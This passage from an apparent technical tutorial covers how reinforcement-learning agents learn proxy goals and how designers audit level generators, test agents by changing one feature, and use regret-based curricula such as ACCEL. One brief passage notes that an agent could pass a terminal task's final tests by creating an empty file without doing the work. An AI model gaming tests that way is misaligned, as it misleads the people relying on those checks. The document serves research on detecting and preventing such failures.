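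This result is a warning that training will rarely or never penalize the proxy. It does not show whether the rate is low or zero, and longer training can correct the proxy only if the rate is above zero.

The bound applies to one proxy at a time. If an auditor checks 20 proxies on the same 3,000 levels and finds no distinguishing level for any of them, the bound that holds for all 20 together is about 0.2 percent.

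The sample also has to come from the distribution that training will use. If an agent will train on a fixed set of 500 Procgen levels, the auditor can check all 500 and needs no bound. If the generator adapts during training, the auditor can't infer much about later levels from a sample of early ones.

### Finding candidate proxies in Procgen

The third step takes imagination, but an auditor can start with proxies from earlier experiments. Langosco and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which an auditor can check for by asking whether an agent would do well by always moving one way, going to one place, looking for one colour or shape, or collecting something that is useful only as a means to the reward. Based on the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the auditor can also ask whether the agent would do well by following another player or by relying on a condition that never changes in training,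 such as monsters always being present.

The table applies the first three steps to six unmodified Procgen games, mainly using the descriptions in an appendix by Cobbe and colleagues.

| Game | What varies | What stays fixed | Proxy goal to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platforms, crates, obstacles | The coin is at the far right | Run to the right-hand end |
| Maze | Walls, maze size, position of the cheese | The cheese is the only thing to find | Go to anything that is not wall or floor |
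| Leaper | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs | The finish line is beyond the last lane | Keep moving away from the start |
| Climber | Platforms, most stars, monsters | The last platform has a star | Climb to the top |
| Jumper | Layout, obstacles | An on-screen compass points to the carrot | Go where the compass points |
| Miner | Positions of boulders, diamonds and the exit | The number of diamonds is roughly constant | Collect the usual number, then leave |

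Only the CoinRun proxy has direct experimental support. The rest are hypotheses, and some fit the reward better than others. An agent that climbs straight to the top in Climber misses the reward for each star it skips and the bonus for collecting them all. An agent that follows the compass in Jumper loses reward only when the compass is wrong.

The descriptions also show that Leaper levels with more lanes of road tend to have more lanes of water. An agent could use the number of road lanes to guess the width of the river, though this correlation does not create a new goal.

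In Plunder, by contrast, the generator rules out an obvious proxy. The player has to shoot enemy ships, identified by a picture in the corner of the screen, and spare friendly ones. The types of both vary, so an agent that learned to shoot one particular type of ship would soon lose reward.

Written descriptions can mislead an auditor. The appendix entry for Maze says that the generator controls the walls and the size of the maze but does not mention where it puts the cheese. Someone who read only that entry might list the cheese's position as fixed. The appendix does say elsewhere that generators usually place objects at random, and sampling a few dozen mazes would show whether the cheese's position varies.

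### Solving levels for a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a standard shortest-path algorithm to calculate the highest possible return in each of their mazes, so that they could measure how far an agent fell short. In simple mazes, the same calculation can find the best behaviour for a proxy without training an agent.

To compare "go to the corner" with "go to the cheese", write $d(x,y)$ for the number of steps on the shortest route between two squares. Assume that the mouse stays in the corner once it gets there. For each level in which the mouse can reach both squares, the auditor does the following:

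1. Compare $d(\text{start},\text{cheese})+d(\text{cheese},\text{corner})$ with $d(\text{start},\text{corner})$. If the first is larger, no shortest route to the corner passes the cheese, so the proxy earns nothing.
2. If the two are equal, at least one shortest route passes the cheese. Block the cheese's square and calculate the distance to the corner again.
3. If the distance has increased, or the corner is now out of reach, every shortest route passes the cheese and the level does not separate the goals. If the distance is unchanged, the reward depends on which route the mouse takes.

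Procgen's mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the uncertain case never arises there. It is common on open ground.

An audit should count unsolvable levels separately. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, walls cut off the cheese in about 18 percent of levels where it is in the corner and about 7 percent of levels where it is elsewhere. Every policy earns zero in these levels, so including them would make every proxy seem to fit better than it does. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 percent of levels in each Procgen game are solvable. But in about 7 percent of Jumper levels, a bug starts the player on top of an obstacle or the carrot, and the episode ends after one action whatever the agent does.

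More complex tasks take more work to audit. In their version of Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to consider the order in which the mouse reaches keys and chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of 3 chests, and 5 ways to combine the two sequences so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The program evaluated all 21,600 combinations for every level.

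This kind of exhaustive search is impractical in a platform game with jumps and moving enemies, so an auditor may have to compare the positions of objects instead. For computer tasks like those in *Endless Terminals*, a short script could stand in for the proxy, such as one that only creates a non-empty file with the requested name. If a task's final tests accept that file, an agent can pass them without doing the work.

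### When a proxy fits only 4 percent of levels

The share of levels that a proxy fits can be a poor measure of how dangerous the proxy is. For example, suppose a mouse starts in the bottom left corner of an open 25 by 25 grid, and the generator puts the cheese on a random square in a $k$ by $k$ region in the top right. "Go to the corner" is exactly right only when the cheese is on the corner square, which happens in $1/k^2$ of levels. That is 100 percent for $k=1$, 25 percent for $k=2$ and 4 percent for $k=5$.

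The proxy still earns reward in some of the other levels, because the mouse may run into the cheese on its way to the corner. Any shortest route there crosses between $k$ and $2k-1$ of the region's squares. For $k=5$, that is 5 to 9 of the 25 squares, so the mouse gets the cheese in 20 to 36 percent of levels.

Heading for the corner also shortens the search. A mouse that cannot recognize cheese can walk to the nearest square of the region and then cover the region row by row until it steps on the cheese. For $k=5$, this takes at most 64 steps, while covering the whole grid could take 624. The table compares this mouse with one that sees the cheese and goes straight to it.

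| Region | Cheese exactly in the corner | Route to the corner crosses the cheese | Average steps, straight to the cheese | Average steps, searching the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 100% | 100% | 48 | 48 |
| 2 by 2 | 25% | 50–75% | 47 | 47.5 |
| 5 by 5 | 4% | 20–36% | 44 | 52 |
| 10 by 10 | 1% | 10–19% | 39 | 79.5 |

If each step reduces the value of the reward by 0.1 percent, as in the Procgen experiments, searching the 5 by 5 region lowers the average return by less than 0.01. Training with a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese, even though "go to the corner" is exactly right in only 4 percent of levels. If the cheese could later be anywhere in the grid and the mouse still searched only that region, it would find the cheese only about 10 percent of the time.

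A low score for "go to the corner" therefore does not rule out location as a proxy, and the agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An auditor should add variants such as "search near the corner" to the list, and record both how often each proxy fits and how much reward it loses. With a 10 by 10 region, for example, a mouse that searches near the corner loses about 0.04 reward, which creates a stronger training signal against the proxy.

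### Adding levels that separate the goals

Once an auditor has found a dangerous proxy, the simplest remedy is to mix in levels where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with two generators, one for levels that fit both goals and one for levels that mostly separate them. A share $\alpha$ of training levels came from the second:

$$\Lambda_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{same}}+\alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{separate}}$$

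With ordinary domain randomization, agents needed an $\alpha$ of about 10 percent to learn the intended goal in the corner mazes and in Keys and Chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, an $\alpha$ of 1 percent was enough.

The required share of separating levels also depended on how prominent the proxy was. The dish normally appeared in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When the dish also appeared in only one channel, agents were fairly robust even with fewer separating levels. Longer training also helped. When 0.1 percent of levels were separating levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish if they were trained beyond 200 million steps.

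No single share is safe for every generator, because the 2 percent that removed most of the problem in CoinRun would have been too little in the corner mazes.

If the generator already produces some separating levels, the designer can make them more frequent instead of writing new ones. To raise their share from $r$ to $\alpha$, each must appear more often, relative to an ordinary level, by a factor of

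$$w=\frac{\alpha(1-r)}{r(1-\alpha)}$$

Raising the share of separating levels from 0.1 to 10 percent by reweighting requires giving each one 111 times the weight of any other level. If a training set of 100,000 levels contains only 100 separating ones, the agent will see those 100 so often that it may memorize them. Generating new separating levels avoids this problem. It is also the only option when $r$ is zero, because there are no separating levels to reweight.

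New levels can introduce a new coincidence. Suppose a designer moves the cheese out of the corner only in mazes with a red floor. A mouse could then learn to look for the cheese when the floor is red and otherwise run to the corner. The auditor should therefore repeat steps 2 to 4 on the new mixture. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* also describes generative shift analysis, which may help because it measures how a generator's output changes when someone alters its settings. The designer should check the reward in the new levels too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reward functions may be wrong in rare cases like these, and training on a wrong reward would replace the original fault with a new one.

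### Recording the choices

An audit is more useful if later users of the generator can see what it covered. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that records what a system optimizes, the assumptions behind that choice, and how both change over time. They argue that existing documents about models and datasets do not capture these decisions well. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), a Reward Report has six sections, including one on the intended objective and its possible failures and one that logs changes.

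Gilbert and colleagues designed these reports mainly for systems that keep changing after release, such as chatbots, rather than for training levels. But a designer could add an entry for each fixed feature of a generator, listing the feature's value, the reason for fixing it, the proxies it permits, the share of sampled levels that distinguish those proxies from the intended goal, and the number of levels sampled. The reason matters because it may not apply to later uses of the generator, as happened with CoinRun.

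The entry should also name the generator's version. The first release of CoinRun painted information about the character's velocity onto the screen, and the Procgen release does not, so an audit of one version could miss a cue in the other. Procgen's maintainers recommend installing a specific version, and they have left known bugs in place so that others can reproduce published results.

### Features that nobody lists

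An audit's main limit is that people can check only the features they think of. Brightness in the green colour channel, which influenced many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, would be easy to miss. Expressive range analysis has the same limit. For example, a plot of difficulty against linearity would not show that the coin is always on the right. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* notes that the method's usefulness depends mostly on whether the chosen measures are relevant.

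It helps to have a second person check the generator, and part of the search could be automated. An auditor could erase the cheese from images of sampled mazes and train a small network to predict where it had been. If the network does better than random guessing on new mazes, something in the generator makes the position predictable, even if nobody has thought of it. With the cheese in a 5 by 5 corner of a 25 by 25 grid, the network could be right 4 percent of the time, compared with 0.16 percent for guessing among all the squares. This test is a suggestion, not an established method, and it would find only clues to the cheese's position. It would not reveal that the cheese is always yellow, because erasing the cheese also erases its colour.

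Sampling levels also would not reveal a fixed feature that lies outside the levels, such as the agent's early lack of skill in the tree-chopping experiment.

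## Testing a trained agent by changing one feature at a time

An audit can show which proxy goals a generator permits, but not which of them an agent has learned. To find that out, a tester can stop the training, change only one feature of a level and record where the agent goes. For a mouse trained with cheese in the top right corner, the tester copies a maze, moves the cheese to the bottom left in the copy and runs the mouse in both. The walls, colours and starting square are identical, so any consistent difference in behaviour across many such pairs comes from the cheese's position.

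The return is not enough to interpret the result:

| What the mouse does after the cheese moves | Return | Final distance from the cheese | Final distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese | 1 | None | Large |
| Goes to the corner | 0 | Large | None |
| Gets stuck on the way | 0 | Large | Large |

The last two mice earn the same return, so only a record of their routes separates the wrong goal from the capability failure.

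### Changing only the picture

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the appearance of a simple platform game, in which a character runs and jumps to the right. A single configuration file sets the game's 93 parameters. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, grouped into six suites. The two settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter, such as the background, while the physics and the reward stay the same.

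To show why this isolates the cause, the team separates the game's state $s$, such as the character's position, from the image $o$ that the agent receives. A visual setting $\xi$ determines the probability $O_\xi(o|s)$ of each image in a given state. The agent's probability of taking action $a$ in that state is then

$$\pi_\xi(a|s)=\sum_o \pi(a|o)\,O_\xi(o|s)$$

Suppose an agent jumps at the edge of a cliff 90 percent of the time against a black background and 20 percent of the time against a purple one. Changing the background then has the same effect as replacing the agent with a worse one in the same game. Theorem 4.2 generalizes this to agents that act only on the current image. Any drop in performance must come from the agent's response to the new images, because nothing else has changed. The theorem does not show that a better agent could have avoided the drop, since heavy noise, for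 example, might hide the cliff from any agent.

For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten networks and repeatedly tested them in both settings during training. They kept the best result that each network achieved on each measure, then averaged these results:

| What changed | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 12% |
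| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2% |

Results varied widely within suites, which the averages do not show. Adding other characters with 27 different appearances had no effect on success, but adding seven shapes identical to the agent's own character cut it by 92 percent. When networks trained on a black background were tested on purple, lime and indigo ones, their success fell by 99 percent. The drop was only 19 percent for networks trained on red, green and blue backgrounds, so a little variety in training prevented most of the failure.

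The order of the suites is specific to this experiment. The team chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same type of agent, to include both mild and severe failures, and the layout suite has only one pair. Covering parts of the training images with random colours improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs but left large gaps.

### Moving forward without finishing

Some visual changes barely affected how far the agent ran but often stopped it from completing the level. Darkening the edges of the image reduced distance by 2 percent and success by 80 percent. Changing the layout from cyan to red reduced distance by 4 percent and success by 63 percent.

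The definitions help explain this. If $x_0$ and $x_T$ are the character's horizontal positions at the start and end of an episode, then

$$\text{distance}=x_T-x_0,\qquad \text{progress}=\frac{x_T-x_0}{490},\qquad \text{success}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_T-x_0\ge 490\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A nearly perfect run covers about 500 units. If every run shortened from 500 units to 485, the average distance would fall by only 3 percent, but the success rate would fall from 100 percent to zero. The success rate can therefore exaggerate a slight loss of skill. The two columns may also describe different versions of the agent, because a network's best distance and best success rate can come from different points in its training.

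These agents behave like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, but for a different reason. They are rewarded for covering new ground and penalized for jumping, standing still and taking time, with no coin and no bonus for finishing. An agent that keeps running right but falls short is therefore pursuing the intended goal with less skill, which is a capability failure. The benchmark's trajectory measures depend only on the character's horizontal position, so a tester could not use them to detect a wrong destination. A tester looking for a proxy goal has to add a measure, such as which object the agent touches first or how close it comes to the reward's old location.

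Return can also hide failures, because an agent that does badly in both settings has a small gap in return, which could be mistaken for robustness. Success can mislead too. A policy that always presses "right" and "jump" without looking at the screen finishes 59 percent of the time, more often than the trained agents did on average in five of the six test suites. Its return is about −5,000, mainly because constant jumping is penalized, whereas the trained agents' worst suite average was −936. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore interpret success and return together. The blind policy is also a useful baseline, much like the invisible coin in CoinRun, because it shows how much an agent can achieve without using what it sees.

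### Pong agents that follow the opponent

A test of this kind revealed a shortcut in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a list of objects and the relations between them instead of on raw images. They converted its policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the decision they examined, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

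This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. In a sample from 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

The team then tested this agent and ordinary image-based agents in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both did about as badly as an agent playing at random. This test is somewhat ambiguous because it removes the cue but doesn't show what the agent would do if the cue pointed to the wrong place.

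A second version, Lazy Enemy, makes the two cues conflict. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build it without the game's source code, by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the opponent's height in two places, and the team had to find the one that controls the paddle, because the game immediately undoes any change to the other. The tool holds the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent, so the opponent's height stops tracking the ball exactly when the agent has to return it.

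Blüml, Tatai and colleagues later ran six types of agent on both versions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Training algorithm | Original Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Scores collapsed for five of the six agents. The IMPALA agent's small drop is within the uncertainty of the scores, so an agent can learn the game without depending heavily on the opponent's paddle. IMPALA differed from the others in both network and algorithm, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

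The earlier experiment included a control showing that PPO can learn to win the changed game. A PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 on Lazy Enemy, but one trained on Lazy Enemy scored 18.1 there. A few human players scored −13.7 on ordinary Pong and −12.2 on Lazy Enemy. They did about as badly as the failing agent on Lazy Enemy, but the change did not lower their scores.

The tree and the changed games together are strong evidence that the agents learned a shortcut. It is less certain that they also had a proxy goal, "line up with the opponent's paddle", because these studies report scores and not paddle movements. A tester could settle this by recording how far the agent's paddle is from the opponent's paddle and from the ball as the ball arrives. An agent with the proxy goal would stay level with the opponent's paddle, while an agent merely confused by the new situation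 would follow neither the paddle nor the ball.

The first team's agent worked from a list of objects, so they could fix the problem simply by removing the opponent from the list and retraining the agent. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

### Making the game easier

An agent that fails in a harder game may have failed only because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore mostly use changes that should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. The HackAtari collection now contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation stops every car in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. With the cars stopped, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and the PPO agent's from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

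To check that the changes made the games easier, the team had about 130 people play 15 games. Scores rose in 13 of the variations and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. But each person played the variation after about half an hour with the original, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, which could not help the agents because they could not learn during their tests.

If an agent fails after a game is made easier, greater difficulty can't be the reason, but several other explanations remain. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. When the team removed the dangers, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The reward explains this failure, though it looks like the agent learned a wrong goal, because punching monkeys earns more than the rescue in the original game. In the earlier HackAtari experiment, a PPO agent trained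 without the dangers also scored 0, so it never learned the rescue.

An agent's score may also drop because the images are unfamiliar. Recolouring the player red in Boxing reduced the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1, although the rules had not changed. The agent may have failed to recognize its own character. Training a second agent on each variation, as in the Pong experiment, shows whether the changed game is learnable. A record of the first agent's movements helps to show what it was doing.

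### Looking inside the policy

Testers can also examine how an agent chooses its actions by using an attribution map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a decision. For the image-based Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as an observer would expect if the agents tracked the ball. The maps were misleading because they show that an object matters but not how the agent uses it. Testers need to check such internal evidence with a behavioural test, as with the CoinRun critic, whose predictions did not match the actor's behaviour.

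A decision tree is more informative because a person can follow each step. However, researchers usually train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour, and the tree can act differently from the network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, calls this mismatch information loss. The thesis presents SYMPOL, a method that trains the tree directly, so the agent acts using the same tree that a person reads. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports average returns in *Pendulum*, a standard control task, of −191 for a network, −1,251 for a small tree copied from a network and −323 for a SYMPOL tree.

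The same work includes an example of a fixed feature. In DistShift, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal square without stepping in lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The SYMPOL agent solved this level consistently by keeping an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall, and avoiding lava. Its tree contained no rule for seeking the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with ordinary networks. When they trained a SYMPOL agent with both in random places, its tree included rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the randomized levels.

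Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, but "capability failure" may be the better description. The agent followed a fixed set of responses to nearby squares, which stopped working in the new layout, and it did not walk competently to the old goal. In either case, one could see from the tree what was missing before anyone moved the goal, whereas with the networks someone would have had to think of that test first.

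Readable policies have drawbacks. In *Lunar Lander*, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, the SYMPOL tree scored −57 on average, while the network scored 241. SYMPOL trees contained about 50 nodes on average, which a person can check, but a much larger tree would be hard to follow. The questions in a tree also need meaningful inputs, such as "lava ahead" or "height of the opponent's paddle". If they were about thousands of separate pixels, the tree would be too hard to read in practice.

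### Features that matter only together

Testing features one at a time can miss a goal that depends on either of two features. Suppose a mouse has learned to fetch anything that is yellow or wedge-shaped. It still fetches a yellow wedge of cheese if a tester changes only its color to red or only its shape to round. Together, these tests suggest that the mouse recognizes cheese by something other than color or shape. But if the tester makes the cheese both red and round, the mouse ignores it.

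The size of such an effect is called an interaction. Write $V_{00}$ for the average return with neither feature changed, $V_{10}$ and $V_{01}$ for the return with one changed, and $V_{11}$ for the return with both changed. The interaction is

$$I=V_{11}-V_{10}-V_{01}+V_{00}$$

For this mouse, $I=0-1-1+1=-1$, although neither change has an effect by itself. An interaction of zero would mean that the combined effect of the two changes equals the sum of their separate effects.

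Finding interactions between features takes many more tests. With $n$ features and $k$ alternative values for each, there are $nk$ single changes and $\tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}k^2$ pairs of changes. The table shows the counts for 93 features, the number of parameters in the platform game, with one alternative value each. The last column assumes 128 episodes per test, as in that benchmark.

| Features changed together | Number of tests | Episodes |
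|---|---|---|
| One | 93 | 11,904 |
| Two | 4,278 | 547,584 |
| Three | 129,766 | About 16.6 million |

With three alternative values per feature, the number of single changes rises to 279 and the number of pairs to 38,502. Testing pairs also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, testing an agent with no weaknesses would produce about 5 in the single tests and 214 in the pairs, even with only one alternative value per feature.

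Whether this is practical depends mostly on whether the tester has to train new agents. Cherepanov and colleagues used about 500 GPU-hours for their 34 pairs of settings, but those hours went into 340 training runs. Someone who already has an agent only has to run it. Blüml and colleagues tested 12 types of agent on 50 versions of their games, with 30 episodes each, or about 18,000 episodes in total. At that scale, testing all pairs of changes is practical for a game with seven variations. With 30 episodes per version, testing each change alone would take 210 episodes per agent and testing every pair another 630, provided that all the variations can be combined.

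For longer lists of features, a tester can change many at once. If each of the 93 features has a 50 percent chance of changing in each test setting, 45 random settings have at least a 95 percent chance of including every pair in all four combinations. Testing each pair separately would take 4,278 tests. But each random setting changes about 46 features, so an agent that fails under a single filter would probably fail in all of them, and the tester would learn little about the cause. The method is more useful for an agent that has already passed the single-feature tests.

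When such an agent fails, the tester can undo half of the changes and test it again. If one feature is responsible, repeated halving finds it among 93 in about seven steps. If the agent fails only when two features change together, those features may end up in different halves, and the agent will pass both tests. The tester then has to restore some of the changes and try other combinations, starting with features that the audit found to coincide with the reward.

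## Choosing training levels by regret, and where that fails

An audit or test finds a proxy goal only if someone thinks to check the right feature. An adaptive generator reduces this dependence by searching for levels where the agent does badly and training it on those. If a mouse always runs to one corner, it will fail in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the generator can find those mazes even if nobody suspected that the corner mattered.

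A generator that measures failure only by low returns will favour mazes that no mouse could solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with an adversary, the part of the training program that picks levels. In most runs, walls cut off the cheese in about 80 percent of the mazes the adversary collected. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

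Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent's return with the best return achievable in the same level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An impossible maze has zero regret, because even the best policy earns nothing there. A maze the mouse already solves well also has near-zero regret. Regret is high only if the mouse could reach the cheese but fails to, or takes far too long.

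### Minimizing the worst case

Ordinary training raises the average return over a level distribution that the designer has chosen. Minimax regret training lets the adversary choose the distribution. For any policy, the adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and training looks for the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

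In the earlier corridor example, 99 percent of levels have the coin at the right end, so always going right has an average regret of only 0.01 under the designer's distribution. But the adversary can choose a level with the coin on the left every time, and there the same policy has a regret of 1. Going to the coin has zero regret in every level, so it is the better policy no matter how rare the left-coin levels originally were.

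Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Unlike Theorem 1, this result does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. The proof has four steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
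2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these.
4. When the policy can see the level, its regret under a distribution equals its shortfall from the best average return. The shortfall in deployment is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution has a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

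These results describe idealized training. A real algorithm has to search an enormous number of levels and usually has to estimate regret without knowing the best achievable return.

### Replaying and editing levels

One practical method is prioritized level replay. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) explains that the original version keeps a buffer of past levels from which the agent seems to have the most left to learn. At the start of each episode, it either returns to one of these levels or trains the agent on a new one. This version has no robustness guarantee. The robust version, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, trains the agent only on levels from the buffer:

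1. In some rounds, generate a batch of new levels, run the agent in them without training it, and estimate its regret in each.
2. In the other rounds, draw levels from the buffer, train the agent on them and update their regret estimates.
3. After each round, keep the levels with the highest estimated regret and discard the rest.

If the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent has a minimax regret policy. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

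Replay can use only levels that the generator happens to produce. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds editing to replay. After training the agent on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy of the level, such as adding or removing walls. It then runs the agent in the edited copy without training the agent, and keeps the copy if its estimated regret is high.

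Editing works well only if similar levels have similar regret, so that a small change to a useful level often produces another useful one. Parker-Holder and colleagues started ACCEL with empty rooms in their maze experiments, and the edits gradually produced complex mazes.

### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both methods with domain randomization in three small worlds, each on a 13 by 13 grid:

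| World | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese on a random square | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also tried 0 and 100 percent. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels they reached the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys, which shows that they had misgeneralized the goal and not lost skill in general.

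The shares in the table are hard to compare with the 2 percent that removed most of the problem in CoinRun, because the games and networks differ and Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2 percent.

The regret methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended goal when 1 percent of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some needed even fewer. The most successful combination, ACCEL with a program that calculated each level's exact regret, was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 0.001 percent.

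Under the published settings, domain randomization and ACCEL would each draw about 1.6 million levels from the generator in a standard run of 200 million steps. If 0.001 percent of levels are distinguishing, only about 16 of those would be. Domain randomization trains on each of the 16 once, whereas ACCEL can keep them, replay them and make similar levels.

In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization at the smallest shares was still less robust after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret methods were after 200 million. The regret methods also did better when the proxy was conspicuous, and their results changed little with the number of input channels that showed the dish.

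Regret training took more computing time than domain randomization because the program also had to run the agent in levels it did not train on. A run in either cheese world took about 80 minutes with regret training and 40 with domain randomization.

It wasn't always thorough either. For each setting in Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent on 122 versions of a single maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Agents trained with the better methods got the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed in certain ones.

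### When the regret estimate is wrong

A program can calculate exact regret in a small grid, but rarely in a more complex environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested a general-purpose estimate:

$$\hat G=\text{highest return earned so far in the level}-\text{current average return in the level}$$

This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the agent has never opened more than one and still averages one. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0. The adversary then discards the level even though the agent could still improve there.

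In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance, and the adversary had no evidence of how much better the agent could do. Replay with the same estimate was less affected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility hurt it by letting the adversary follow the biased estimates further. With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in the same world.

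Parker-Holder and colleagues used another estimate of regret, positive value loss. It roughly measures how often and by how much an agent's results exceed its network's predictions. This estimate could have a similar weakness. A mouse that goes to an empty corner does worse than its network predicted, so the maze might receive a low score even though the true regret is high.

### Levels that the generator cannot produce

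Theorem 2 assumes that the adversary can choose the levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The adversary does not need to know what the proxy goal is.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese. If the generator never put the cheese outside the corner, neither editing nor replay could find a maze that separated the goals, and the regret methods failed as domain randomization did. In a further experiment, edits could put the cheese on a random square. ACCEL then found plenty of mazes that separated the goals and could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the generator produced none.

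The editing rules also matter when such levels are merely rare. In one variant, each edit ended by repositioning the cheese, which landed outside the corner only as often as it did in the generator's levels. If that happened 1 percent of the time, about 99 percent of the edited copies of a useful maze would have the cheese back in the corner. This variant did worse than the one that left the cheese where it was.

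The generator's designer must therefore also decide what the edits may change. If the floor is always brighter under the cheese and no edit can separate the two, no adversary can generate a level that reveals that the mouse is following the bright floor. Adaptive generation reduces the need to guess which feature an agent has learned, but the designer still has to let each relevant feature vary.

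Regret methods can work even when the available levels don't cover every case. In another test, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Regret methods made these levels more common in training and in some cases produced agents that found cheese throughout the maze. Domain randomization did badly regardless of the region's size.

Regret training could make matters worse if the reward is wrong in rare levels. Suppose that in one maze in 100,000, a bug rewards the mouse for touching a particular wall and gives nothing for reaching the cheese. A mouse that correctly goes for the cheese has high regret in that maze, so the adversary will keep choosing it until the mouse learns to touch the wall. Ordinary training would hardly ever encounter the bug. This is an inference from how the method works, not a result from these experiments.

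### When the agent cannot see the whole level

Theorem 2 also assumes the agent knows which level it is in. In the foggy corridor, where the agent's glimpse of the coin is correct 90 percent of the time, following the glimpse has a regret of 0.1 wherever the coin is. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, so minimax regret selects following the glimpse even if 99 percent of the coins are on the right and always going right would earn 0.09 more on average.

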